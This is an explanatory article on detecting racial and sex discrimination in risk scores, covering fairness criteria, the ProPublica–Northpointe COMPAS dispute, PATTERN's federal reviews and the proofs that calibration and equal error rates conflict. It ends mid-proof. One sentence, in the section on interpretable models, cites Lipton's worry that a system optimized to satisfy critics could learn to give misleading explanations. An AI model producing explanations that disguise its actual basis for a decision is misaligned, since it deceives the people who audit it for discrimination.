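# Detecting discrimination in risk scores: fairness audits, model explanations and the conflict between fairness criteria

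## Risk scores and two ways to check them for discrimination

A risk score is a number that states a person's estimated probability of some outcome, such as rearrest after release from jail or default on a loan, or ranks people by that probability. Judges consult risk scores when deciding whom to hold before trial, and banks rely on them to decide who gets credit. There are two broad ways to check whether the scores discriminate by race, sex or another protected attribute, meaning a characteristic on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. An outcome audit compares a model's scores and errors across groups without looking inside the model. Model inspection examines what the model uses and how, either by reading the model or by applying tools that explain its output.

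### How a score is made and used

Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes on the subject use the example of Archie, who is under arrest. A court must decide whether Archie waits for trial in jail or at home, and it wants to know whether the police will arrest Archie again before the trial. It can't know this in advance, but the court system has records of earlier defendants who waited at home.

A developer turns those records into a score. Each past case has a set of inputs (age, charge, number of earlier arrests) and a label, which records whether the person was rearrested. A learning algorithm then searches for a formula whose scores are as close as possible to the labels, for example by minimizing the sum of the squared differences. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe the ideal result as a kind of lookup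 table that holds, for every combination of inputs, the share of people with that combination for whom the outcome occurred. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so real data cannot fill such a table, and the formula approximates it instead.

The score becomes a decision only when someone sets a cut-off, the score above which the court or lender treats a person as high risk. Where to put it depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose Archie's probability of rearrest is p. Release goes wrong with probability p, and detention is needless with probability 1 − p. If a needless detention costs F and a release that ends in rearrest costs M, detention is the cheaper choice once p exceeds F / (F + M). With equal costs the cut-off is 0.5. A court that considers needless detention three times as bad as the other mistake should use 0.75. A lender that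 earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $9,000 on a default should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 0.1. So a risk of 20 percent gets a defendant released and a borrower refused. (Consumer credit scores run the other way, with high numbers for people likely to repay, but the reasoning is the same.)

### One group of 100 people

Take an invented group of 100 defendants. The court releases all of them, whatever their scores, and the police rearrest 40.

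| | Labelled high risk | Labelled low risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not rearrested | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Four rates can be read off this table:

- The base rate, the share of the group for whom the outcome occurs, is 40 out of 100, or 40 percent.
- The false positive rate, the share labelled high risk among people for whom the outcome does not occur, is 20 out of 60, or 33 percent.
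- The false negative rate, the share labelled low risk among people for whom the outcome occurs, is 10 out of 40, or 25 percent.
- The positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk for whom the outcome occurs, is 30 out of 50, or 60 percent.

The 20 people whom the model flagged but the police never rearrested count as errors in both the second and fourth rates, but each rate divides by a different total. A defendant who would not have been rearrested cares about the false positive rate, which is the share of such defendants whom the model wrongly labels high-risk. A judge who sees a high-risk label cares about the positive predictive value, which is the share of those labels that are correct. Much of the disagreement over fairness in risk scores arises because people have different rates in mind.

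"Positive" here means that the bad outcome occurs. In hiring, it usually means a good candidate, which swaps the meanings of the two error rates. *Classification* warns that this often causes confusion. The table is complete only because the court released everyone. If the court had jailed the 50 people labelled high risk, nobody could have filled in the left-hand column.

### Four conditions for comparing groups

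In an outcome audit, auditors make one such table for each group and compare the tables. Researchers have proposed dozens of conditions that a fair score should meet, and four come up very often. Here R is the score, A is the group, Y = 1 when the outcome occurs and Ŷ = 1 when the person is labelled high risk.

- Calibration within groups: in every group, a score of z is followed by the outcome in a share z of cases, so that P(Y = 1 | R = z, A = a) = z for every group a.
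- Predictive parity: at a given cut-off, the positive predictive value P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) is equal across groups.
- Error-rate balance, also called equalized odds: the false positive rate P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) and the false negative rate P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) are each equal across groups.
- Demographic parity, also called statistical parity: the share labelled high risk, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), is equal across groups.

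Calibration within groups applies to every value of the score, while the other three conditions, as written here, depend on the cut-off. It is also the condition that ordinary training tends to produce by default. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained a standard model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, took no steps to make it fair, and found it close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. They expect the same result wherever the inputs reveal group membership. Calibration guarantees nothing about any one person, because a score of 0.3 means only that the outcome occurs for 30 percent of the people who receive it.

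A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2018) show this in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* with two made-up groups of parolees. Of 1,000 women, 500 fail on parole; of 1,500 men, 1,000 do. The false positive and false negative rates are 40 percent in both groups, so error-rate balance holds exactly. Demographic parity nearly holds, with 50 percent of the women and 53 percent of the men labelled high risk. Predictive parity fails, because 60 percent of the women labelled high risk go on to fail (300 of 500), compared with 75 percent of the men (600 of 800), so the label is wrong more often for women. Berk and colleagues created the men's group by doubling the number of women who fail and leaving everything else alone, so the groups differ only in their base rates. Better modelling cannot fully remove this kind of conflict, because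 calibration within groups and error-rate balance cannot both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. This conflict lay behind the dispute over COMPAS, a recidivism score used in Broward County, Florida.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law defines discrimination through two doctrines, not through any of these four conditions. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and usually involves intent. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification.

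The second doctrine, disparate impact, goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. According to the same textbook's chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, the employer had introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination took effect. A disparate impact case now has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice selects one group at a markedly lower rate. The employer can then argue that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer's aims with less disparity.

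For the first step, US employment regulators suggest the four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If the table above described one group of borrowers, with default in place of rearrest, the lender would approve 50 percent of them. If it approved 70 percent of another group, the ratio would be 0.71, which is below the 0.8 threshold. Mathematically, the rule is a relaxed version of demographic parity, and computer scientists have sometimes treated it as the whole of the law. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, object to this, noting that the regulator itself called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". An unequal result may be lawful if it has a good justification. They also object to equating disparate treatment with using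 race as an input. A firm that deliberately picks a proxy, an input that carries information about race and can stand in for it, may be treating people differently by race even if it never records their race.

The Supreme Court has not extended disparate impact to claims under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, where a challenger has to show a discriminatory purpose. This affects challenges to bail and parole scores, because the state makes those decisions. For private lenders and employers, the doctrine rests on statutes, and *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) records growing scepticism toward it in the Trump administration.

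### What each check can find

An outcome audit mainly addresses disparate impact, because a disparate impact case starts by comparing rates between groups. Model inspection mainly addresses disparate treatment, which depends on what the decision was based on. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in US consumer finance, describes lenders dividing the work in much the same way. To prevent disparate treatment, firms review a model's inputs one at a time. They check whether each input is a protected attribute, whether it correlates strongly with one, and whether it has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Some firms keep red, yellow and green lists. To test for disparate impact, firms compare results, for instance by dividing one group's approval rate by another's. The input review comes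 first, and only the riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, go on to the full comparison of results.

Each check can miss a problem that the other finds. If a lender adds five points to every woman's risk score, but another input happens to lower women's scores by five points on average, men and women might be refused at equal rates. An audit for demographic parity would then find nothing, though anyone who read the formula would see the added points. If a lender's formula contains only income and existing debt, an inspector would find no protected attribute in it, yet refusal rates could still differ widely by race. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes more generally that fair outcomes can come from an unfair procedure and unfair outcomes from a fair one, so neither audit substitutes for the other.

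Inspection also matters for disparate impact once an audit has found a gap, because the audit's outcome measures do not identify the input responsible. These measures describe populations, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) stresses that by construction they cannot explain a single decision. Plaintiffs need to find the responsible input to propose a less discriminatory alternative, but this is hard because they rarely know how the business works from the inside. When a model combines many inputs, it is not even clear which "practice" they should challenge.

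Outside critics therefore tend to start with outcomes. *When Machines Discriminate* (2026), from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, defends disparate impact liability on the ground that companies keep their models secret, or make them so complex that differential treatment is very hard to discover, while its effects remain visible. This is a good argument for people without access to the model, but a weaker one for a regulator who can demand the formula. Even the formula may not show whether a model discriminates, because a model with enough inputs can reconstruct race or sex from them when neither is listed.

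### The early case for interpretable models

The idea that people should be able to look inside a model to check it for discrimination is about as old as modern interpretability research, which studies how to make models understandable to humans. Later work kept returning to the arguments that two papers made for this idea in 2016 and 2017.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that people ask for interpretable models when the standard measures of performance, which need only predictions and true outcomes, leave out something they care about. Fairness was one of his main examples. Courts were already using predictions of recidivism to decide whom to detain, and neither accuracy nor AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person who did not) gave much assurance that the predictions did not discriminate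 by race. The model in the invented table, for example, is right about 70 people in 100, and its accuracy would be the same if all 20 false positives were of one race.

Lipton noted that the credit-scoring company FICO trained its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, and gave interpretability as a reason. But he was wary of explanations produced after the fact for models too complex to read. He pointed out that admissions officers and employers had justified their choices by citing virtues such as "leadership" and "originality", which often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and that a system optimized to satisfy its critics could learn to give similarly misleading explanations.

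Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, attributed the need for explanations to what they called incompleteness. Unlike uncertainty, which a statistician can quantify, incompleteness means that the developer's statement of the problem leaves something out. For example, a bank may want a fair classifier for loan approval but be unable to write down everything it means by "fair", or to list every confounding factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. If the system can explain its reasoning, a person can at least check that reasoning for faults nobody thought to specify.

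They also conceded that some researchers had already turned fairness into formal criteria, and that rigorous work on those criteria was flourishing without interpretability. Anyone who has settled on error-rate balance, for example, can test for it with two tables and some arithmetic. This narrows the case for looking inside a model to finding discrimination that no chosen criterion covers and searching for causes.

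Both papers argued from examples and reported no experiments on whether explanations help people catch discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim did propose such experiments, which would judge an explanation by results such as "less discrimination" in the task at hand. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a similar test on models that detect hate speech. People used explanations of individual predictions to try to tell which predictions were biased. Some explanation methods helped them considerably, including occlusion, which removes part of the input and measures how much the output changes.

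## Comparing outcomes by race: the COMPAS scores in Broward County

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an outcome audit of COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a set of risk scores from the company Northpointe, now called Equivant. ProPublica concluded that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe and a group of criminologists examined the same defendants and concluded that the scores were not biased. The two sides mostly agreed on the arithmetic, but they divided the same counts by different totals, and each treated its own result as the test of fairness.

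ProPublica also released its data, which made the audit unusually easy to check. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) described it as perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness and identified a mistake in it that earlier users had missed.

### Assembling the records

An auditor needs to know each person's score, group and later outcome, and no single office in Broward County held all of this. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters assembled the data. They chose Broward because it is a large county that used COMPAS when deciding whom to release before trial, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office responded to a records request with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The reporters dropped anyone assessed at parole, probation or another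 later stage, which left 11,757 pretrial defendants.

COMPAS scores come from a survey of more than 130 questions, some of which staff answer from official records. Each defendant received at least three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of recidivism, of violence and of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are rankings, not probabilities, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of rearrest. An auditor therefore can't test calibration within groups in the strict sense, but can check whether defendants with the same score are rearrested at the same rate in each group.

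To find out what happened next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, running to April 1, 2016, from the county clerk's website. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. Misspelled names and wrong birth dates caused some false matches. In a random sample of 400 cases, the reporters found errors in 3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points. They added jail and prison records to see how long each person had been free, and used the sheriff's classification of each defendant's race.

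### Defining the outcome and the cut-off

Northpointe's guide for practitioners described the recidivism score as a prediction of a new misdemeanor or felony within two years, so ProPublica counted a person as a recidivist if a new offense led to an arrest within two years of the assessment. It left out traffic tickets, some violations of municipal ordinances, arrests for missing a court hearing, and charges for crimes committed before the assessment. These choices affect all the numbers below, and a new arrest is a flawed measure of a new crime because it depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does.

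ProPublica also chose to treat every score of 5 or above as high risk because, according to the same guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. It later repeated the test with a cut-off of 8.

### The table of errors

ProPublica kept 7,214 defendants for its main comparison, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. "High risk" here means a score of 5 or more.

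| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, labelled low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, labelled high risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, labelled low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, labelled high risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |

The rates follow by division:

- The false positive rate is 805 / (990 + 805) = 45 percent for Black defendants and 349 / (1,139 + 349) = 23 percent for white defendants.
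- The false negative rate is 532 / (532 + 1,369) = 28 percent for Black defendants and 461 / (461 + 505) = 48 percent for white defendants.
- The positive predictive value is 1,369 / (805 + 1,369) = 63 percent for Black defendants and 505 / (349 + 505) = 59 percent for white defendants.
- The rearrest rate among people labelled low risk is 532 / (990 + 532) = 35 percent for Black defendants and 461 / (1,139 + 461) = 29 percent for white defendants.
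- The base rate is 1,901 / 3,696 = 51 percent for Black defendants and 966 / 2,454 = 39 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica based its case on the scores' false positive and false negative rates, which clearly violate error-rate balance. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have been labeled low-risk.

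Predictive parity comes much closer to holding. The four-point gap in positive predictive value is about as large as chance alone might produce in groups of this size, but the six-point gap among people labelled low risk is too large to be explained by chance alone. Both gaps run opposite to ProPublica's charge, because Black defendants had a new arrest more often than white defendants with the same label. Someone who looked only at these two rates might conclude that the labels slightly understated the risk of Black defendants.

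Raising the cut-off did not remove the difference in false positive rates. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, it found false positive rates of 16 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The separate score for violence showed a similar pattern, with false positive rates of 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants. Only 21 percent of the Black defendants and 17 percent of the white defendants rated medium or high on that score were arrested for a violent crime within two years.

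The reporters also compared men and women and found a different kind of failure. Of those rated high risk, an estimated 61 percent of men had a new arrest within two years, compared with 48 percent of women. The same rating therefore meant a lower risk for a woman, and a judge who did not know this would overestimate her risk of rearrest. Northpointe sold a version of the test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

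### What "45 percent more likely" means

"Machine Bias", the ProPublica news story that accompanied the audit, also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to be predicted to commit a future crime. This figure came from a statistical test that separated the effect of race from the effects of criminal history, later recidivism, age and gender.

The figure comes from a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants. The quantity it predicts is whether a person scored 5 or higher. If p is the probability of such a score, the fitted equation is

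ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.526 + 0.477 × Black + 0.269 × (number of prior offenses) + other terms,

where "Black" equals 1 for Black defendants and 0 for white defendants. The other terms cover the remaining racial groups, age group, sex, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person had a new arrest within two years. All of them are zero for a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and has no new arrest. For him the equation gives p = 17.9 percent. For a Black man who is otherwise identical it gives 25.9 percent. The second number is 45 percent larger than the first.

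The 45 percent figure applies to one type of defendant, and the gap shrinks as other risk factors add up. For a man under 25 with five prior offenses, the same equation gives a probability of 76 percent if he is white and 83 percent if he is Black, which is about 10 percent higher. The coefficient of 0.477 multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by 1.6 in both cases, but when p is already high, it has little room to rise.

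The regression shows that Black defendants received higher scores than white defendants who resembled them on these few characteristics, but it can't show that the COMPAS formula uses race. The survey has more than 130 questions, so any answer left out of the regression that affects the score and differs by race could produce the same coefficient. Researchers who later tried to reconstruct the formula argued that the way the score depends on age might explain part of the difference.

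### The replies

Northpointe responded in a 2016 report by Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan. As Barenstein recounts, they grouped defendants by label, where ProPublica had grouped them by outcome, and calculated how often each label was wrong. Of the people labelled high risk, 37 percent of the Black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants had no new arrest. Of those labelled low risk, 35 percent of the Black defendants and 29 percent of the white defendants did have one. These rates matter more to the judge who reads the label than to a defendant wrongly labelled high risk. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race, which was similar for the two groups. In the table above, the label matches the outcome for 64 percent of Black defendants and 67 percent of white defendants.

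Besides the error table, ProPublica had fitted a Cox model, which estimates how quickly people are rearrested and can include those followed for only a short time. Northpointe pointed out that this model gave a lower accuracy figure. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded this but denied any manipulation, arguing that the model accounts for time and could properly include the extra cases.

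The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a longer rebuttal in September 2016. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* reanalyzed ProPublica's data on 5,278 Black and white defendants. The criminologists stressed that they were not advocating for COMPAS or for the use of risk scores in sentencing. They worried that a faulty study would turn policymakers against risk assessment in general just when policymakers might use it to reduce imprisonment.

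They first compared AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people. It was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants, so COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each group. This is limited evidence of fairness because each figure compares defendants only with others of the same race. Adding two points to every Black defendant's score, with no upper limit on the scale, would not change the ranking among Black defendants or their AUC.

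Their second test would catch such a change. They used regressions to predict a new arrest from the COMPAS score, age and sex, and then checked whether adding race improved the prediction. Without the score in the equation, being Black multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.45. With the score included, the multiplier fell to 1.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. Nor did the effect of an extra point on the score differ by race. Flores and colleagues concluded that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of rearrest for Black and white defendants. The raw rates mostly agree:

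| COMPAS label | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low (1 to 4) | 35% | 29% |
| Medium (5 to 7) | 56% | 53% |
| High (8 to 10) | 75% | 73% |

By this standard, which comes from educational and psychological testing, a gap in average scores is not evidence of bias if it matches a gap in outcomes. Flores and colleagues faulted ProPublica for ignoring the standard. But using it is a choice about what fairness requires, and the error rates still differ. Their own tables, which use a slightly different sample from ProPublica's, show false positive rates of 42 percent for Black defendants and 22 percent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 percent for Black defendants and 50 percent for white defendants.

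Their other criticisms vary in strength, but they were right that ProPublica had read too much into one result from its Cox model. ProPublica concluded that the score performed differently by race because high scores separated likely recidivists from others somewhat less sharply among Black defendants. But that difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000 people. The error table doesn't depend on this result.

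They also objected that Northpointe had developed the recidivism score for people on probation and parole, not for pretrial defendants. This is a serious criticism of Broward County, which was giving the score to pretrial defendants every day, but it is less persuasive against an audit that tested the score on the people receiving it.

Another objection was to the cut-off. COMPAS labels scores low, medium or high, and ProPublica had merged medium with high. Flores and colleagues recommended trying the split both ways. When they merged medium with low instead, the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants, while the false negative rates rose to 62 and 80 percent respectively. The gap in false positive rates narrowed from 20 percentage points to 9, but the ratio between the groups grew from roughly two to nearly three, so whether the disparity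 improved depends on which measure is used. ProPublica had already reported much the same result.

Finally, they thought it odd that the regression behind the 45 percent figure predicts a score from a rearrest that came after it. That is odd as a description of how the score came about, but it makes more sense as a way to compare people who had the same outcome, which is also what a false positive rate does. The regression is therefore open to the same disagreement as the error table. Even when a given score corresponds to the same risk for both races, the coefficient for race can be positive once the regression holds the outcome fixed.

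The two sides' standards were bound to conflict because the base rates differed, at 51 and 39 percent. No counting error by either side explains the dispute.

### A mistake in the follow-up period

But the data both sides used did contain an error. Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did this research independently of the agency, found it in 2019 by plotting the dates of defendants' assessments.

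ProPublica's records ended on April 1, 2016, so it could observe people for two full years only if they were assessed on or before April 1, 2014. ProPublica applied this limit to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. Suppose two men were assessed on the same day in September 2014. Police arrested one of them again in January 2015, so ProPublica included him as a recidivist. The other had no new arrest by April 2016, but ProPublica left him out because it had only about 19 months of follow-up. As a result, all 998 people in the dataset who were assessed after April 1, 2014 were recidivists.

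Barenstein removed these 998 people, which reduced the dataset from 7,214 to 6,216. The two-year recidivism rate fell from 45.1 percent to 36.2 percent. The effect on the other rates was very uneven:

| | Black, original data | Black, corrected | White, original data | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
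| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| New arrest among people labelled low risk | 35% | 27% | 29% | 22% |

The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the correction removed none of them. The false negative rate is calculated only from recidivists. It barely changed, because the recidivists the correction removed had scored much like the rest, with 62 percent at 5 or above compared with 63 percent of the others. The positive predictive value depends on both recidivists and non-recidivists, so removing nearly a third of the recidivists lowered it sharply.

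The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact but somewhat weakens the reply to it. On the corrected data, about half of the white defendants whom COMPAS labelled high risk had no new arrest within two years. The racial gap in positive predictive value also grows, from four percentage points to six, so predictive parity fits the data less well than Northpointe's figures suggested. Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the problem. He also thinks its practical importance may be limited, because the mistake was in the audit data and probably not in the data Northpointe used to build the score.

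### The federal prison tool

The US government now audits one of its own risk scores by race in much the same way. The First Step Act of 2018 required the Justice Department to adopt a risk assessment for federal prisoners and to review it every year. The department's tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk, with separate formulas for men and women, and for general and violent recidivism. Eligible prisoners earn credits toward early release or transfer, and those who remain in the minimum or low category can earn 15 days of credit for every 30 days instead of 10. Version 1.3 is still current, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress.

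The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (August 2024) was then the newest review of PATTERN listed in the Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*. It covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The reviewers worked out how PATTERN would have rated each of them and followed them for three years, counting a new arrest or a return to federal custody as recidivism. PATTERN was not yet in use, so its predictions could not have affected who was released.

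For men, on the general recidivism tool, with medium and high risk together as the high-risk label, the results were:

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 43% | 42% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 41% | 19% | 23% | 41% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 37% | 39% | 25% |
| Positive predictive value | 66% | 72% | 66% | 83% |
| Recidivism among people labelled low risk | 28% | 26% | 27% | 53% |
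| Recidivism compared with white men who have the same score | 6.6 points lower | – | 4.3 points lower | 12.5 points higher |

The error rates of PATTERN's general tool for Black and white men closely resemble those in Broward County, but the positive predictive values differ. In Broward, a high-risk label was slightly more likely to be correct for a Black defendant than for a white one, and Northpointe could base its defense on that. With PATTERN's general tool, the label is less likely to be correct for a Black man, so both the error rates and the predictive values suggest a problem. Black men were also less likely than white men to reoffend at the same score, which means the tool overstates their risk relative to that of white men.

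A group's false positive rate does not by itself show whether a score overstates or understates that group's risk. PATTERN understates the risk of Native American men by a wide margin, and more than half of those it labelled low risk reoffended. Yet their false positive rate is 41 percent, the same as that of Black men.

Broad labels can also hide such differences. Black and white men labelled low risk reoffended at nearly the same rate, although Black men reoffended less often than white men with the same score. The label covers a wide range of scores. Only 4 percent of Black men were in the minimum-risk category, compared with 20 percent of white men, so Black men labelled low risk tended to have scores nearer the cut-off.

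The same agency's tool for violent recidivism, applied to the same prison population, errs in the other direction. Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men with the same score to have an arrest for violence. As in Broward County, Black men had both a higher positive predictive value (36 percent, against 27 percent for white men) and, again, a much higher false positive rate (47 percent against 29 percent).

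A difference in base rates cannot explain the general tool's result for women. Black women reoffended less often than white women (27 percent against 34 percent). A tool that reflected this would tend to give them lower scores, but the average scores were almost identical. Black women had a slightly higher false positive rate (13 percent against 11) and a lower positive predictive value (54 percent against 63). At the same score, they were 7.9 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white women, a gap one point wider than in the previous year's review.

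The National Institute of Justice acknowledges that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness. It gives priority to the standard that Flores and colleagues used, under which the same score should mean the same risk in every group, and it calls PATTERN's failure to meet that standard its leading concern. The Justice Department had already moved the cut-offs in 2022, which reduced racial differences in who is labelled high risk but did not change the scores. The Bureau of Prisons has since begun working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction that could replace rearrest as the outcome. The reviewers think this might remove some of the disparity, but they did not yet know when the data would be ready.

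## Why calibration and equal error rates cannot both hold

No adjustment could make COMPAS or PATTERN pass every fairness test that critics and defenders have applied, unless it made their predictions perfect. Two proofs from the autumn of 2016, which need only school algebra, show why. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that for yes-or-no labels such as "high risk", predictive parity conflicts with error-rate balance when base rates differ. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar theorem for scores that state a probability. Researchers on educational and employment tests had found such conflicts by the 1970s, as Smola and Smola recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), but the COMPAS dispute revived the question.

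### An identity that links the rates

Take a group of n people with base rate p, and write FPR, FNR and PPV for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the positive predictive value. The four cells of the error table then fix a relation between them:

1. The outcome occurs for pn people. The model labels a share 1 − FNR of them high risk, which makes pn(1 − FNR) correct high-risk labels.
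2. Among all high-risk labels, a share PPV is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong. The number of false positives is therefore the number of correct labels multiplied by (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The outcome does not occur for (1 − p)n people. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate.

The n cancels, and what remains is Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

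The first factor is the odds of the outcome in the group. For the invented group of 100 defendants, with a base rate of 40 percent, a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 25 percent, the right-hand side is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33 percent, which agrees with the direct count. The COMPAS rates from ProPublica's original data fit too:

| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
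| Black defendants | 1.06 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 45% |
| White defendants | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 23% |
| Ratio | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

The identity holds for any such table, so the fit is not evidence for or against COMPAS. But the bottom row splits the near doubling of the false positive rate into factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. Among defendants who went on to a new arrest, COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants, which contributes a factor of 1.38. The slightly higher predictive value for Black defendants reduces the gap. These factors do not separate the causes of the gap, since a group's base rate also influences how many of its members score above the cut-off.

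### Equal predictive values force unequal error rates

Now suppose that a county had a label with exactly the same PPV, 0.60, and the same FNR, 0.35, for both groups. With base rates of 51 and 39 percent, the identity leaves no freedom over the false positive rates:

- At a base rate of 51 percent, FPR = 0.51 / 0.49 × 0.40 / 0.60 × 0.65 = 45 percent.
- At a base rate of 39 percent, FPR = 0.39 / 0.61 × 0.40 / 0.60 × 0.65 = 28 percent.

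If the vendor rewrote the questionnaire or switched to another learning algorithm, the false positive rates would stay the same as long as the base rates, predictive values and false negative rates did. Barenstein's corrected base rates of 43 and 30 percent give false positive rates of 33 and 19 percent, which narrows the gap only from 17 points to 14.

The county could instead require equal false positive rates and let the false negative rates differ. Chouldechova calculates the effect for COMPAS if the predictive value for Black defendants must equal the 59 percent observed for white defendants and the false positive rate must also fall to the white figure. The false negative rate for Black defendants must then rise from 28 percent to around 70 percent, which means the label would miss more than two thirds of the Black defendants who were later arrested again.

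The third possibility is to equalize both error rates and give up predictive parity, as in Berk and colleagues' example of hypothetical parolees. The men's odds of failure were twice the women's, so with equal error rates, (1 − PPV) / PPV had to be half as large for men. The high-risk label was therefore right more often for men than for women.

PPV, FPR and FNR can all be equal across two groups with different odds in only two cases. Multiplying both sides of the identity by PPV shows why. If all three measures are equal, the left-hand side is the same for both groups, so the right-hand side must be too, and that is possible only if (1 − PPV) × (1 − FNR) is zero. As Smola and Smola spell out, the label then has either no true positives, which makes it worthless, or no false positives. A label with no false positives can still miss recidivists. A model might flag only 20 percent of future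 recidivists in each group but be right every time, with a PPV of 100 percent, an FPR of zero and an FNR of 80 percent for both groups. For general recidivism, the predictive values of COMPAS and PATTERN by race run from about 50 to 83 percent, well short of the 100 percent in this example.

### The theorem for scores

Courts and lenders often receive a score and not just a label, and a score carries more information. One might hope that the conflict comes from crushing the score into two categories. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that it does not. Call the people for whom the outcome occurs positives, and everyone else negatives. Besides calibration within groups, their theorem has two conditions:

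- Balance for the negative class: the average score of negatives is the same in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: the average score of positives is the same in both groups.

Calibration is meant to ensure that a judge who sees the same score for two defendants has no reason to treat them differently by race. If a score of 0.6 meant a 50 percent risk for one group and 70 percent for the other, a judge who cared about accuracy would take race into account when interpreting it. The two balance conditions extend the requirement of equal error rates to scores with more than two values. When a score can only be 0 or 1, the average score of negatives is the false positive rate, and one minus the average score of positives is the false negative rate.

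The theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The proof starts with what calibration implies for a group's total score. Suppose k people in a group have score v. Their scores add up to kv, and by calibration kv of them are positives. The same is true at every other score, so adding everything up gives

total score of the group = number of positives in the group.

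A group with 300 positives has exactly 300 points of score among its members, however the model spreads them. Now let x be the average score of the group's negatives and y the average score of its positives. In a group of n people, the negatives hold (1 − p)nx points and the positives hold pny. Together they hold pn, so after dividing by n,

(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y).

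On a graph of y against x, this is a straight line. Its slope depends only on the base rate, so two groups with different base rates have different lines. Both lines pass through the point x = 0, y = 1.

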